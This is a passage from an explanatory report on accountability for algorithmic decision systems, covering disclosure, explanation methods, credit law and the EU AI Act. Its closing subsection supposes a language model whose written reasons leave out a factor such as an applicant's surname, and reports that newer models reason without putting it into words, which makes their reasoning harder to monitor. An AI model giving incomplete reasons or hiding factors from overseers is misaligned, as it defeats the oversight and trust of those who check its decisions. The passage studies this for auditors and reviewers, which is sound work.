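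The argument therefore survives these objections, but its conclusion is narrower than some of its supporters want. It establishes that someone must examine consequential decision systems across many cases, but not that the examiner needs the source code or an explanation of each decision. The sepsis model's failings, for example, came to light from its alerts and the patients' diagnoses. The five premises also do not show that the examiner must be independent, since an operator's own developers may have both access and skill. To show that, we would need evidence that developers left to themselves do not look hard enough. The care algorithm is some evidence of this, because its manufacturer had data on 3.7 million patients and ran the decisive comparison after outsiders had brought it their results.

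## Transparency and explainability compared

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its code, its weights or a record of past decisions, to a given audience. Explainability is the degree to which someone can describe the system's workings, or one of its decisions, in terms a given person understands. An examiner or a refused applicant can ask an operator for either. People often demand both together, but either can exist without the other.

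### Two models, published and secret

The invented lender's four-number model is in effect a scorecard with four rows. An applicant with a long residence but no high income scores 0.3, below the cut-off of 0.5, and the lender refuses her. Suppose a second lender scores applicants with a neural network of a billion weights and refuses her too. Either lender can publish its model or keep it secret.

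| | Scorecard with four rows | Network with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Published | She finds her row, sees the 0.3 and sees that a high income would have raised it to 0.9. | Engineers can download and run the model, but they cannot say how the weights led to her refusal. |
| Secret | She sees no scores, but the lender can tell her truthfully that her income was the main reason. | She learns only that the lender refused her, and the lender cannot follow the model's reasoning either. |

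Neither transparency nor explainability implies the other. Publishing a neural network doesn't make it easier to follow, and a lender can explain a scorecard that it keeps secret.

Transparency and explainability are each useful without the other. A researcher with the published network can run thousands of invented applicants through it and count the refusals without understanding its weights. The applicant judged by the secret scorecard can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly, but she has to take the lender's word that income was the real reason for the decision.

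Any explanation discloses something. When a secretive lender tells an applicant that income decided her case, it reveals one fact about its rule. An operator that discloses nothing therefore cannot explain anything, however simple its model. Transparency and explainability also depend on the audience. A lender that shows its scorecard only to the banking regulator is transparent to the regulator but to no one else, and an engineer may understand an explanation that the applicant does not.

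### Where the standard texts disagree

NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar line but adds a third term in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the refused applicant, transparency would show that a model scored her 0.3 and the lender's software turned her down. Explainability would show that the formula added 0.1 for her long residence to a base of 0.2. Interpretability would show that only 30 in 100 past borrowers like her repaid, and that the lender wants at least 50.

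These definitions are not settled even within NIST. An October 2021 draft tied transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision (NIST, 2021). The 2023 framework is under revision. In that framework, as in Bovens, accountability presupposes transparency, but this leaves open what an operator must disclose and to whom.

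Machine learning researchers often use "transparency" for something else. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defines it informally as the opposite of opacity, a sense of understanding the mechanism by which a model works. Lipton looks for this understanding at three levels:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. The four-row scorecard has it, because a person can work through all of it.
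- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. Burrell's spam filter comes close, since every weight belongs to a word, but nobody has an intuitive explanation for the weight of "our".
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Someone can understand the lender's routine of nudging four numbers until the errors stop shrinking and still have no idea that one group will score 0.9.

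Lipton contrasts all three forms of transparency with post-hoc explanations, which draw further information from a model. These include descriptions in words, pictures of what a model has learned, and examples of similar cases. Lipton adds that the division is not absolute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adopts the division, treating transparency as a matter of how a model works internally and post-hoc interpretation as a matter of how it behaves.

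The two usages classify the mixed cases in the table in opposite ways. In Lipton's sense, the secret scorecard is transparent, because a person who had it could follow it, and the published network is not. If transparency means disclosure, the reverse is true. If a law required "transparent models" without defining the term, one lender could therefore publish its weights, another could simplify its model, and both could claim to have complied.

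"Interpretability" is used even less consistently. Lipton uses it to cover both transparency and post-hoc explanation, and concludes that it "refers to more than one concept" (quoted in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2019). Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats it as a property of explanations rather than systems. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023), treat interpretable AI as the alternative to explainable AI, by which they mean opaque models with explanations added afterwards. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer interpretable models even if they are less accurate.

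In the rest of this report, transparency means disclosure. Explainability covers any understanding a person gains, whether by reading the model or from a post-hoc explanation, which is an account that a separate method produces after the decision. "Interpretable" describes only a model whose own workings a person can follow. In these terms, Babic and Cohen's warning is about evidence, because a post-hoc explanation may be easy to understand and still misdescribe the model.

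### Clear rules and bad reasons

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that calls for explanation conflate two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for people to understand, and nonintuitive if people can understand a rule but cannot see why anyone would decide that way.

Suppose the lender discovers that applicants with old cars repay less often, and starts deducting points for a car more than ten years old. This rule is easy to follow, so it isn't inscrutable. But an applicant may wonder what her car has to do with her loan, and repeating the rule to her won't help. Selbst and Barocas say that an inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs a satisfying account of why the rules are what they are.

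That account is hard to give. Old cars may break down more often, leaving their owners with repair bills and less money for the loan. Or car age may be a proxy for living in a poor district. The lender's repayment figures could look the same in both cases. People will tend to accept the rule if they think of the repair explanation and object otherwise. Selbst and Barocas call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a rule and judging it. They think intuition is poorly suited to judging machine learning, which operators often value because it finds relationships that defy intuition. They would instead look at how the operator developed the model, which is close to Kroll's advice to ask about purpose, requirements and rejected alternatives.

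The lender might reply that a rule that predicts repayment doesn't need an explanation of why it works. If car age improves the lender's forecasts, ignoring it would mean refusing some borrowers who would repay and lending to more who wouldn't. That is a serious reason to use the rule, but to weigh it, someone has to know how much accuracy car age adds and which applicants it excludes. The rule itself doesn't include this information.

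A true explanation can also reveal a bad reason. A hospital using the tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined could have told a patient, accurately, that she ranked low because her care was predicted to cost little. She would have understood this, and she could have objected that low costs do not mean good health. The decision would have been unjustified even with an excellent explanation. Conversely, good results in trials can justify using a model that nobody can explain.

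The terminology encourages confusion between explanation and justification. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Biran and Cotton's 2017 classification puts post-hoc explanations under the heading "prediction interpretation and justification". But such an explanation only shows what influenced the model, and whether that was a good reason depends on an outside standard. Zerilli describes the connection better, saying that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. The explanation informs that assessment but cannot replace it.

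### Reasons for refused borrowers in the United States

*Can AI Explain Itself?* notes that American law already requires explanations in some sectors, including credit, and that these requirements would extend to decisions by AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Lawyers call this an adverse-action notice. Saying only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

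The lender must name the factors that actually counted most in its decision, but it can keep its formula secret, like the lender with the secret scorecard. The notice goes to one applicant, who can use it to correct a wrong entry, work on a factor before she applies again, or spot a reason that looks discriminatory.

The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, has long required little depth in the reasons lenders give. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. It must also disclose the actual reason even when the applicant cannot see how that reason relates to creditworthiness; the commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. Applicants may therefore receive true reasons that look senseless to them, and American law does not require the lender to explain the connection. Selbst and Barocas make the same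 criticism in general terms, arguing that techniques for describing a model may satisfy existing law without helping anyone judge whether the basis for its decisions is defensible.

### Who learns what under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires different information for different audiences. It calls the firm that develops a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it (the operator in this report) the deployer. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, as the leasing trade association Leaseurope points out.

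| Provision | Who receives the information | What it is for | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The operator, from the provider | Interpreting the system's output and using it properly | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, through the market surveillance authority | Obtaining the documents they need to carry out their mandates | 2 August 2026 |
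| Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects, from the operator | Understanding the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with the complication below |

Article 13 addresses the case of a bank that buys a score it does not understand. The provider must design the system so that the operator can make sense of its output, and must supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations. The article's heading refers to transparency, but the article is partly meant to provide explainability to professionals, and it gives applicants nothing directly.

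They have to rely on Article 86, which entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, including those a loan officer makes after reading the system's score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that its practical impact may be limited because it remains secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

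The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, complicates the dates. It postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were late. Article 13 is in one of those sections. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections also include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant could argue that her right under Article 86 already exists because Annex III names credit scoring, while a lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

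The transitional rules favour the lender. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a private lender from Article 86 for as long as it keeps using an old model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Even an operator that wants to answer an applicant now cannot yet insist that its provider supply the information Article 13 will require.

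In the meantime, refused applicants may get help from consumer organisations. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the Act since 27 July 2026. An organisation that collects the explanations given to many applicants might notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

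The GDPR right has been in use for longer, and the Court of Justice explained what it requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet found her finances too weak. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score indicated very good credit standing.

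An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, thought the firm had complied, although the firm had provided no further information. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive the personal data used in her score, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this EU law required.

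The Court of Justice confirmed that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court said this right is meant to let them express their point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible, so transparency without explainability does not satisfy the regulation. A firm also cannot excuse itself by arguing that its system is too complicated to explain.

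The judgment suggests that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The invented lender could write to the applicant who scored 0.3 that a high income would have got her the loan, but that she would still have been refused with a shorter residence. She can use that information without seeing any of the four numbers. The lender with the network could produce a similar letter by running its model again with a different income, even though nobody there understands the weights. The letter would be true of that one change, but she could not tell from it whether the rule behind the decision was sensible or fair.

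Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy, and Austrian law as a rule denied access to personal data where it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected this general exclusion. The applicant is entitled to an explanation, but a firm that considers the information secret must disclose it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

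This arrangement leaves the applicant dependent on whoever sees the secret material. CK had reason to doubt the firm's answer because a very good rating hardly fits with a refusal over 10 euros a month. If a firm gave false reasons that did fit the refusal, the applicant would probably never notice. An authority or court that could see the actual rule and scores might notice, if it had the skill to compare them.

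## Transparency and the limits of disclosure

A court or authority that can see a firm's secret rule may catch a false explanation. Kroll and colleagues consider it naive to extend this access to everyone by having the operator publish its source code along with the inputs and outputs of its decisions. They accept that disclosure can help, and that it can work alongside the technical methods they recommend. But they consider publishing source code often unnecessary, because cryptography offers alternatives, and often insufficient. Their reasons for calling it insufficient include arguments both for disclosing less and for disclosing more.

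### Where publication falls short

Some secrecy is legitimate. The US tax agency, the IRS, may screen tax returns for signs that accompanied evasion in earlier audits. If it published those signs, evaders could remove them from their returns and continue evading tax. Kroll and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The danger is greatest when a sign is easy to change and only loosely connected to what the operator wants to know. A lender may also have a legitimate interest in keeping its formula from competitors, and statutes often forbid operators to publish the medical or financial records behind their decisions.

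Disclosure may also achieve little if the designers never planned for anyone to check the system. In their 2016 summary, Kroll and colleagues gave the example of a health service that wants to show that its patients' records are safe from hackers. Even with all the code, a reviewer would have to rule out every possible way in. If the designer encrypted the stored records, the reviewer would only have to check when the system encrypts and decrypts them and how it stores and uses the keys. Kroll and colleagues concluded that overseers should first decide what they need to know about a system, and that designers should then make sure overseers can find it out.

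Random draws are also hard to check because outsiders cannot tell how many times the program was run. Imagine that a city has ten flats to give away and 1,000 applicants. Its program assigns every applicant a random number, and the ten lowest numbers win. The city publishes the code, the list of applicants and the winners, who include the housing director's nephew. Anyone who reads the code can confirm that each applicant had a 1 per cent chance in a single run. But running it again produces different winners, so nobody can tell whether the director ran it once or kept running it until the nephew won. With 300 runs, the nephew would have about a 95 per cent chance of winning at least once, and a computer could finish them in minutes. The city could record the seed, the starting value from which the program generates its random numbers, so that others can repeat the draw. Even then, the director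 might have tried hundreds of seeds and kept one that made the nephew win.

A system that keeps learning may have changed before anyone examines it. If people who enter a certain query click the second link more often than the first, a search engine may swap the two. When a model updates after every query, any published copy is immediately out of date. To reconstruct an earlier result, a reviewer would need the code, the data and a record of exactly when the software interacted with its users. This is less of a problem for a lender that retrains its model once a year, because the lender can keep each version and note the dates it was in use.

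Publishing a rule does not prove that the operator followed it. Kroll and colleagues imagine a person who has been searched or audited by officials and wonders whether she was chosen under the rule or on a bureaucrat's whim. An applicant who has the invented lender's four-row scorecard can work out her own score and compare it with the decision. But she can't tell whether the lender waived the cut-off for a director's friend without seeing other applicants' files, and publishing those would expose those applicants' finances. With tax audits, even the fact that someone was chosen may be sensitive.

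Only the first of these problems, legitimate secrecy, is a reason to keep a rule from the public. The lottery and search engine examples show that operators should also keep records such as seeds, old versions and logs, and hand them over with the code. An agency that cites Kroll and colleagues to justify disclosing nothing is therefore using only part of their argument.

### Gaming and trade secrets

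In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that when operators claim disclosure would enable gaming or reveal trade secrets, the claim often serves their own interests. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others has different interests and knows things they do not. Cofone and Strandburg treat public agencies as agents of the public. They treat private firms that decide about credit, jobs or housing the same way, because the law gives such firms duties towards the public. Lenders might dispute that description. But the argument mainly depends on a weaker point, and it is hard to deny that disclosure exposes an operator to consequences such as lawsuits and embarrassment, while most of the benefits go to other people.

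According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold:

- The system relies on an imperfect proxy for what it is meant to judge.
- People can change the feature it measures.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- The change makes them look more deserving without making them so.

The lender's rule about old cars might meet all four conditions, if an applicant could cheaply register a relative's newer car in her name. Income usually fails the last condition, because a borrower who finds a better-paid job really is more likely to repay. Applicants cannot game the choice of training data or of what the model predicts, because the designer controls both.

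Accurate rules are usually hard to game. A charity that hired people who had volunteered ten hours a week for five years could safely publish that rule, because hardly anyone would do so much unpaid work to fake an interest in community service. A single ten-hour stint would be easy to fake, but it is also a poor sign of commitment, so the charity should look for a better one. Cofone and Strandburg allow an exception for signs that are accurate only by coincidence. For example, police may be able to identify a gang's members by watching who enters its hideout, until the gang learns of this and moves. The tax agency's signs, which are Kroll and colleagues' main example, could also meet all four conditions, but a general warning that people will "game the system" does not meet them.

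Trade secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by letting firms recover their investment before rivals copy them. An agency that writes its own software spends public money and has no rivals. A vendor that builds a system to an agency's order can include the cost of development in its price. A firm that sells a standard product has a stronger claim to secrecy, but that claim is normally limited because competitors are allowed to take the product apart or invent it independently. Competitors can rarely do either with a scoring system, because its results are scattered across thousands of individual decisions and often only the operator has the data. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the firm needs to recover its costs.

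### Error rates as a first disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg argue that operators should start by publishing figures that applicants cannot game and competitors cannot copy: the distribution of decisions across social groups and the "error profile", or how often the system makes each kind of mistake. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person concerned, and false if it is wrong from society's point of view. If loan decisions are judged by repayment, a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay, and a false negative is the refusal of someone who would.

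Of the invented lender's 400 past borrowers, for example, 190 repaid and 210 did not. The table shows the mistakes the lender would have made about them with each of two cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Approved but did not repay (false positives) | Refused but repaid (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 of 210 (29%) | 50 of 190 (26%) |
| 0.6 | 10 of 210 (5%) | 100 of 190 (53%) |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both error rates are moderate and about equal. A regulator might ask whether the lender could cheaply do better, perhaps by adding a third question. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender avoids 50 more bad loans but turns away more than half of the good borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg describe a risk-averse lender like this. They think its caution might be right for some loans but wrong for student loans, since education benefits society as well as the borrower. They would therefore require the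 lender to justify the imbalance, and to disclose more if it can't do so.

The same figures help in judging an operator's excuses for secrecy. If both error rates are high, there is little innovation to protect, and Cofone and Strandburg would usually require extensive disclosure. If both are low in every group, the design is probably sound, and a commercial vendor has its strongest case for keeping some of it secret. An operator that tolerates many false positives can hardly claim that it must hide its rule to prevent a few more. The lender with the 0.6 cut-off could make that claim more plausibly, but it also rejects many good borrowers, and disclosure might help some of them get its mistakes corrected.

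Differences between groups in the rate or type of error raise the most suspicion. A system that is wrong about 10 per cent of people overall could be right 97 per cent of the time for the majority and only 65 per cent of the time for a minority of about 22 per cent. Two groups can also have the same overall error rate while one gets most of the undeserved benefits and the other most of the undeserved refusals. Marked differences would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the operator could rebut. Disclosure would proceed in stages, from the system's objective and data sources to redacted code or confidential access for an auditor.

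This test has two weaknesses. First, the lender knows whether its 400 borrowers repaid because it lent to all of them, but it will not normally learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more closely, and they treat an operator's inability to produce an error profile as a warning. They also point out that anyone with the decisions can compare approval rates without knowing which decisions were right. Second, the figures depend on the standard used to count errors. The hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an error profile based on costs would have raised little concern. Cofone and Strandburg want errors measured against the ideal criteria for the decision, but they would accept an approximation from the operator's own training or test data,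 where a wrong target may go unnoticed.

### A public that can say no

Even if an operator proved to a trusted auditor that it had followed its rule in every case, the public might still object to the rule, or to having the system at all. The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba defends openness on this ground in the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* (2021). The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 requires federal agencies to release records, with some exceptions, to anyone who asks. Its purpose was to let people take part in governing themselves, which they cannot do if only auditors see the evidence. Bloch-Wehba criticises Kroll and colleagues for defining accountability in a way that leaves developers much of their discretion and permits a great deal of secrecy, as long as people can be sure the operator followed the rules.

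The criticism is a little harsh, since Kroll and colleagues also want the public to be able to verify decisions. But verification comes after someone has chosen the rule. Bloch-Wehba observes that people subject to algorithmic policing usually want the decision not to happen, rather than an explanation or a statement of the general rule. A law that Washington State passed in April 2020 gives them a chance to say so. Public agencies there must write an accountability report, invite comments on it and hold at least three community meetings before they develop, buy or use facial recognition. No proof about how the software runs could replace those meetings. The argument applies less directly to a private lender, whose customers have no vote on its cut-off.

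Existing disclosure law often fails to cover important systems. The Freedom of Information Act does not directly cover private contractors, and Bloch-Wehba cites a study of 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. When contracting, agencies could require vendors to share information and count a bidder's reliance on trade secrecy against it. Agencies would also have to disclose which systems they use. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2017 but would not tell it which systems the city was using.

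Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether even complete disclosure is enough for accountability. Bloch-Wehba quotes the conclusion of their 2018 article, *Seeing Without Knowing*, that "transparency alone cannot create accountable systems". They ask people to look at the political and social setting in which a system operates. For a score that flags travellers at a border, this would include how much time officers have for each case and whether they feel free to ignore a flag, neither of which is in the code. Bloch-Wehba accepts that most people could not use the information she wants released, but she argues that journalists and civil society groups could, and that accountability cannot begin without it.

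### What Canada disclosed

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of the AI systems that federal bodies use. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They counted answers in the register's standard fields and coded the written descriptions using a framework that covers algorithms, bureaucratic procedures and human discretion. One author did the first round of coding, and all four authors then settled disagreements through discussion, without calculating how often they agreed. They studied only what the register contains, not how the systems perform.

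About 86 per cent of the systems were meant for government employees, mostly to save time or reduce workloads. For 24.4 per cent, the entry did not specify the data used. Entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the output, and many did not mention that it could be wrong. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is only a hint or requires a check.

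The register does not list Chinook by name, a well-known tool that Canada's immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files into short summaries for its officers. Immigration lawyers have complained of generic refusals. Das and colleagues could not establish whether the government left Chinook out or listed it under another name. The department says Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. By that definition, it would not belong in an AI register, however much it affects applicants. A register of all software that shapes decisions about people would avoid this gap, but it would be longer and harder to maintain.

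Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". The warning is fair, but their study also supports Bloch-Wehba's case for openness. Because the register was public, outsiders could count the 46 systems from Microsoft and see what information was missing.

The immigration department published far more about another system, which sorts applications for temporary resident visas by risk before officers handle them. Canada requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for such systems. This is a questionnaire whose weighted answers place a system at a level from I to IV and determine which safeguards it needs. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the visa system's assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards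 and limited impact. Applicants could not see how officials had judged their files, so they compared cases and tried to work out the criteria.

The study found two further mismatches. The documents described a uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on where they stood in the international system of travel restrictions. Applicants also experienced long waits as a harm in themselves, which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post about their visas may be unusually worried or unlucky, and their theories are not evidence of what the software did, but they can help show what applicants wanted to know. A questionnaire about a system's general risks does not give an applicant the reasons for her refusal.

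### What to disclose, and to whom

The Canadian documents might be useful to a researcher but of little help to an applicant. Cofone and Strandburg also recommend choosing the audience for each kind of information separately, and most objections to disclosure are much weaker once an operator does this.

| What the operator discloses | Audience | Why the objections do not rule it out |
|---|---|---|
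| The system's existence, purpose, target, supplier and data sources, and how staff use its output | The public, before use begins | People need it to oppose a system, and it seldom helps anyone game one |
| Decisions and error rates by group, with the method of calculation | The public | It reveals neither the formula nor anyone's file |
| Her own data and the main reasons for the decision | The decision subject | She can correct mistakes without seeing other people's records |
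| Code, weights, old versions, logs, random seeds and case files | An auditor, regulator or court that must keep them confidential | Cheats and competitors do not see them, and the reader can have the necessary skills |

Some operators should publish the entire rule. A state pension agency, for example, has no competitors, and a formula based on age and past contributions gives people almost nothing to manipulate. The tax agency should disclose much less. It can tell the public that it scores returns and how often its audits find nothing wrong, but only an overseer should see the signs it looks for.

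Confidential access moves part of the problem to the overseer. Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors and agencies have their own interests, and that it matters who pays them. Even an honest and skilled overseer faces the same difficulty as the person who wonders why officials searched her. If the tax agency hands over a list of signs and a copy of its code, the overseer still needs evidence that the agency ran that code.

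## Explanations as evidence for an auditor

For each taxpayer it audited, the tax agency could give its overseer a page naming the entries in the return that led to the audit. The page would be easier to read than a list of signs and a copy of the agency's code, but it would be a claim about the model and might be wrong.

### One approval, explained three ways

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. The hypothetical lender's model, for example, is the four-row scorecard itself, so there is no separate description that could be wrong.

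For larger models, operators often use feature attributions, which divide a model's score among its inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

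Suppose a lender wants to explain why an applicant with a high income and a long residence scored 0.9. An applicant with neither would have scored 0.2, so income and length of residence have to account for the other 0.7. Shapley's method starts from 0.2, adds the two factors one at a time in each possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

| Order | High income adds | Long residence adds |
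|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5) | 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9) |
| Residence first | 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9) | 0.1 (from 0.2 to 0.3) |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.7. With ten inputs there would be 3,628,800 orders, so programs usually take short cuts.

An auditor might instead remove one answer at a time from the finished application. Removing the high income lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.3, and removing the long residence lowers it by 0.4, to 0.5. These losses add up to 1.0, more than the 0.7 that the Shapley values divide, because removing either advantage also removes the 0.3 bonus for having both. Both totals are correct, because the Shapley values share out the credit for the score, while the removals show how much the applicant would lose if one fact about her were different.

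Attributions also depend on the starting point, and an auditor who isn't told what it is cannot tell what they measure. SHAP usually measures from the model's average score, not from an applicant with no advantages. The model's average score over the lender's 400 old borrowers is 0.475, and from there the same applicant's Shapley values are only about 0.26 for income and 0.16 for residence.

Counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice suggested might satisfy the GDPR, identify a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. With the lender's cut-off of 0.5, this applicant would have lost the loan without her high income but kept it without her long residence. Her residence therefore made no difference to the outcome, even though its Shapley value is 0.25. If the cut-off were 0.6, removing either advantage would have led to a refusal, but her Shapley values would be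 the same. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes precursors of both kinds of explanation: influence scores for someone refused a loan, and a separate technique for calculating how much that person's data would have to change for the loan to be approved.

Anyone who can run the model can easily check a counterfactual, since it predicts one result, but it also leaves a lot out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a refused borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, and objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person. One borrower can pay off $1,000 next week, while another would find it easier to change jobs, and the model's data may not show which change is easier for a particular borrower.

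### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

An operator that supplies an explanation may have reasons to make it misleading, and can do so. But attributions can be wrong even when everyone is honest. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested attributions on the principle that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to predict the model's output from it.

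The lender's model shows how this works. Averaged over the old borrowers, a high income raises the score by 0.45 and a long residence raises it by 0.25. Someone who knew only these two effects and the average score of 0.475 could rebuild the scorecard like this:

| Applicant | Actual score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Long residence only | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| High income only | 0.5 | 0.575 |
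| Both | 0.9 | 0.825 |

The rebuilt scores are close, but they miss the bonus for the combination because a sum of separate effects cannot represent it. The match, measured by R², is 0.92 for the lender, where 1 means the predictions are perfect and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

Selbæk and Hammer did the same with 13 real datasets and four types of complex model. They computed the explanations on one part of the data and tested the rebuilt predictions on another. SHAP's average R² was 0.798 and LIME's was 0.540. Two methods that plot each input's typical effect scored in between. Part of LIME's problem was scale, since its R² rose to 0.762 once the program could rescale each input's effect. When they shuffled SHAP's effects among the input values, its R² dropped to −0.416, so a worthless explanation does fail this test.

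An R² of about 0.8 is good for a summary, but it leaves a fifth of the variation in the model's output unexplained, and an auditor examining one refusal cannot tell whether the explanation fits that case. Selbæk and Hammer also dropped a dataset on which the explanation of one model was far worse than predicting the mean, because that result dominated every average that included it. They disclose the omission, and it is defensible in a comparison of methods, but an auditor would particularly want to know about a failure that large.

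Explanations of the same decision can also conflict. Selbæk and Hammer cite work by Krishna and colleagues showing that explanation methods routinely disagree about which inputs drove a prediction. Selbæk and Hammer's own experiments suggest that no method is best in every case. SHAP beat one of the plotting methods by 0.096 on real data, where inputs such as income and age tend to be related, but did slightly worse than that method on artificial data with unrelated inputs.

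If an operator reports that its explanations score well on an established measure of quality, an auditor should ask which measure it used before giving the score any weight. Selbæk and Hammer tested five such measures by damaging explanations on purpose and checking whether each measure scored the original higher. Two of them did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Another two, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, did so only about a third of the time. The fifth worked when the damage was random noise, but it usually scored a shuffled explanation higher than the intact one.

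Rudin's deeper objection is that an explanation can predict a model's output well and still be false about how the model works. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce many of the model's predictions. An explanation based on that imitation could attribute a defendant's predicted arrest to his being Black, although the original model never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake in its 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a reoffending score, when it fitted a formula that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, because that comparison does not depend on how the score is calculated.

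A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that a classifier responded to. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which can make both the explanation and the classifier look better than they are.

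### Reasons that language models write

An operator could also give its files to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model may leave out something that affected the answer, even though the text reads like a record of how it reached its decision. Suppose it approves a loan application, then refuses one that is identical except for a foreign surname, and mentions the surname in neither case. The written reasons would be incomplete, even if they sounded sensible.

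Recent models may make this text less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that readers are less able to catch problems. Both companies were describing weaknesses in their own products, which makes the reports more believable. Neither company's finding shows how often the written reasoning is false. But if a model can solve a problem without writing down the steps, then when it leaves a factor out of its written reasons, that is weak evidence that the factor played no part.

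### Rudin's case for readable models

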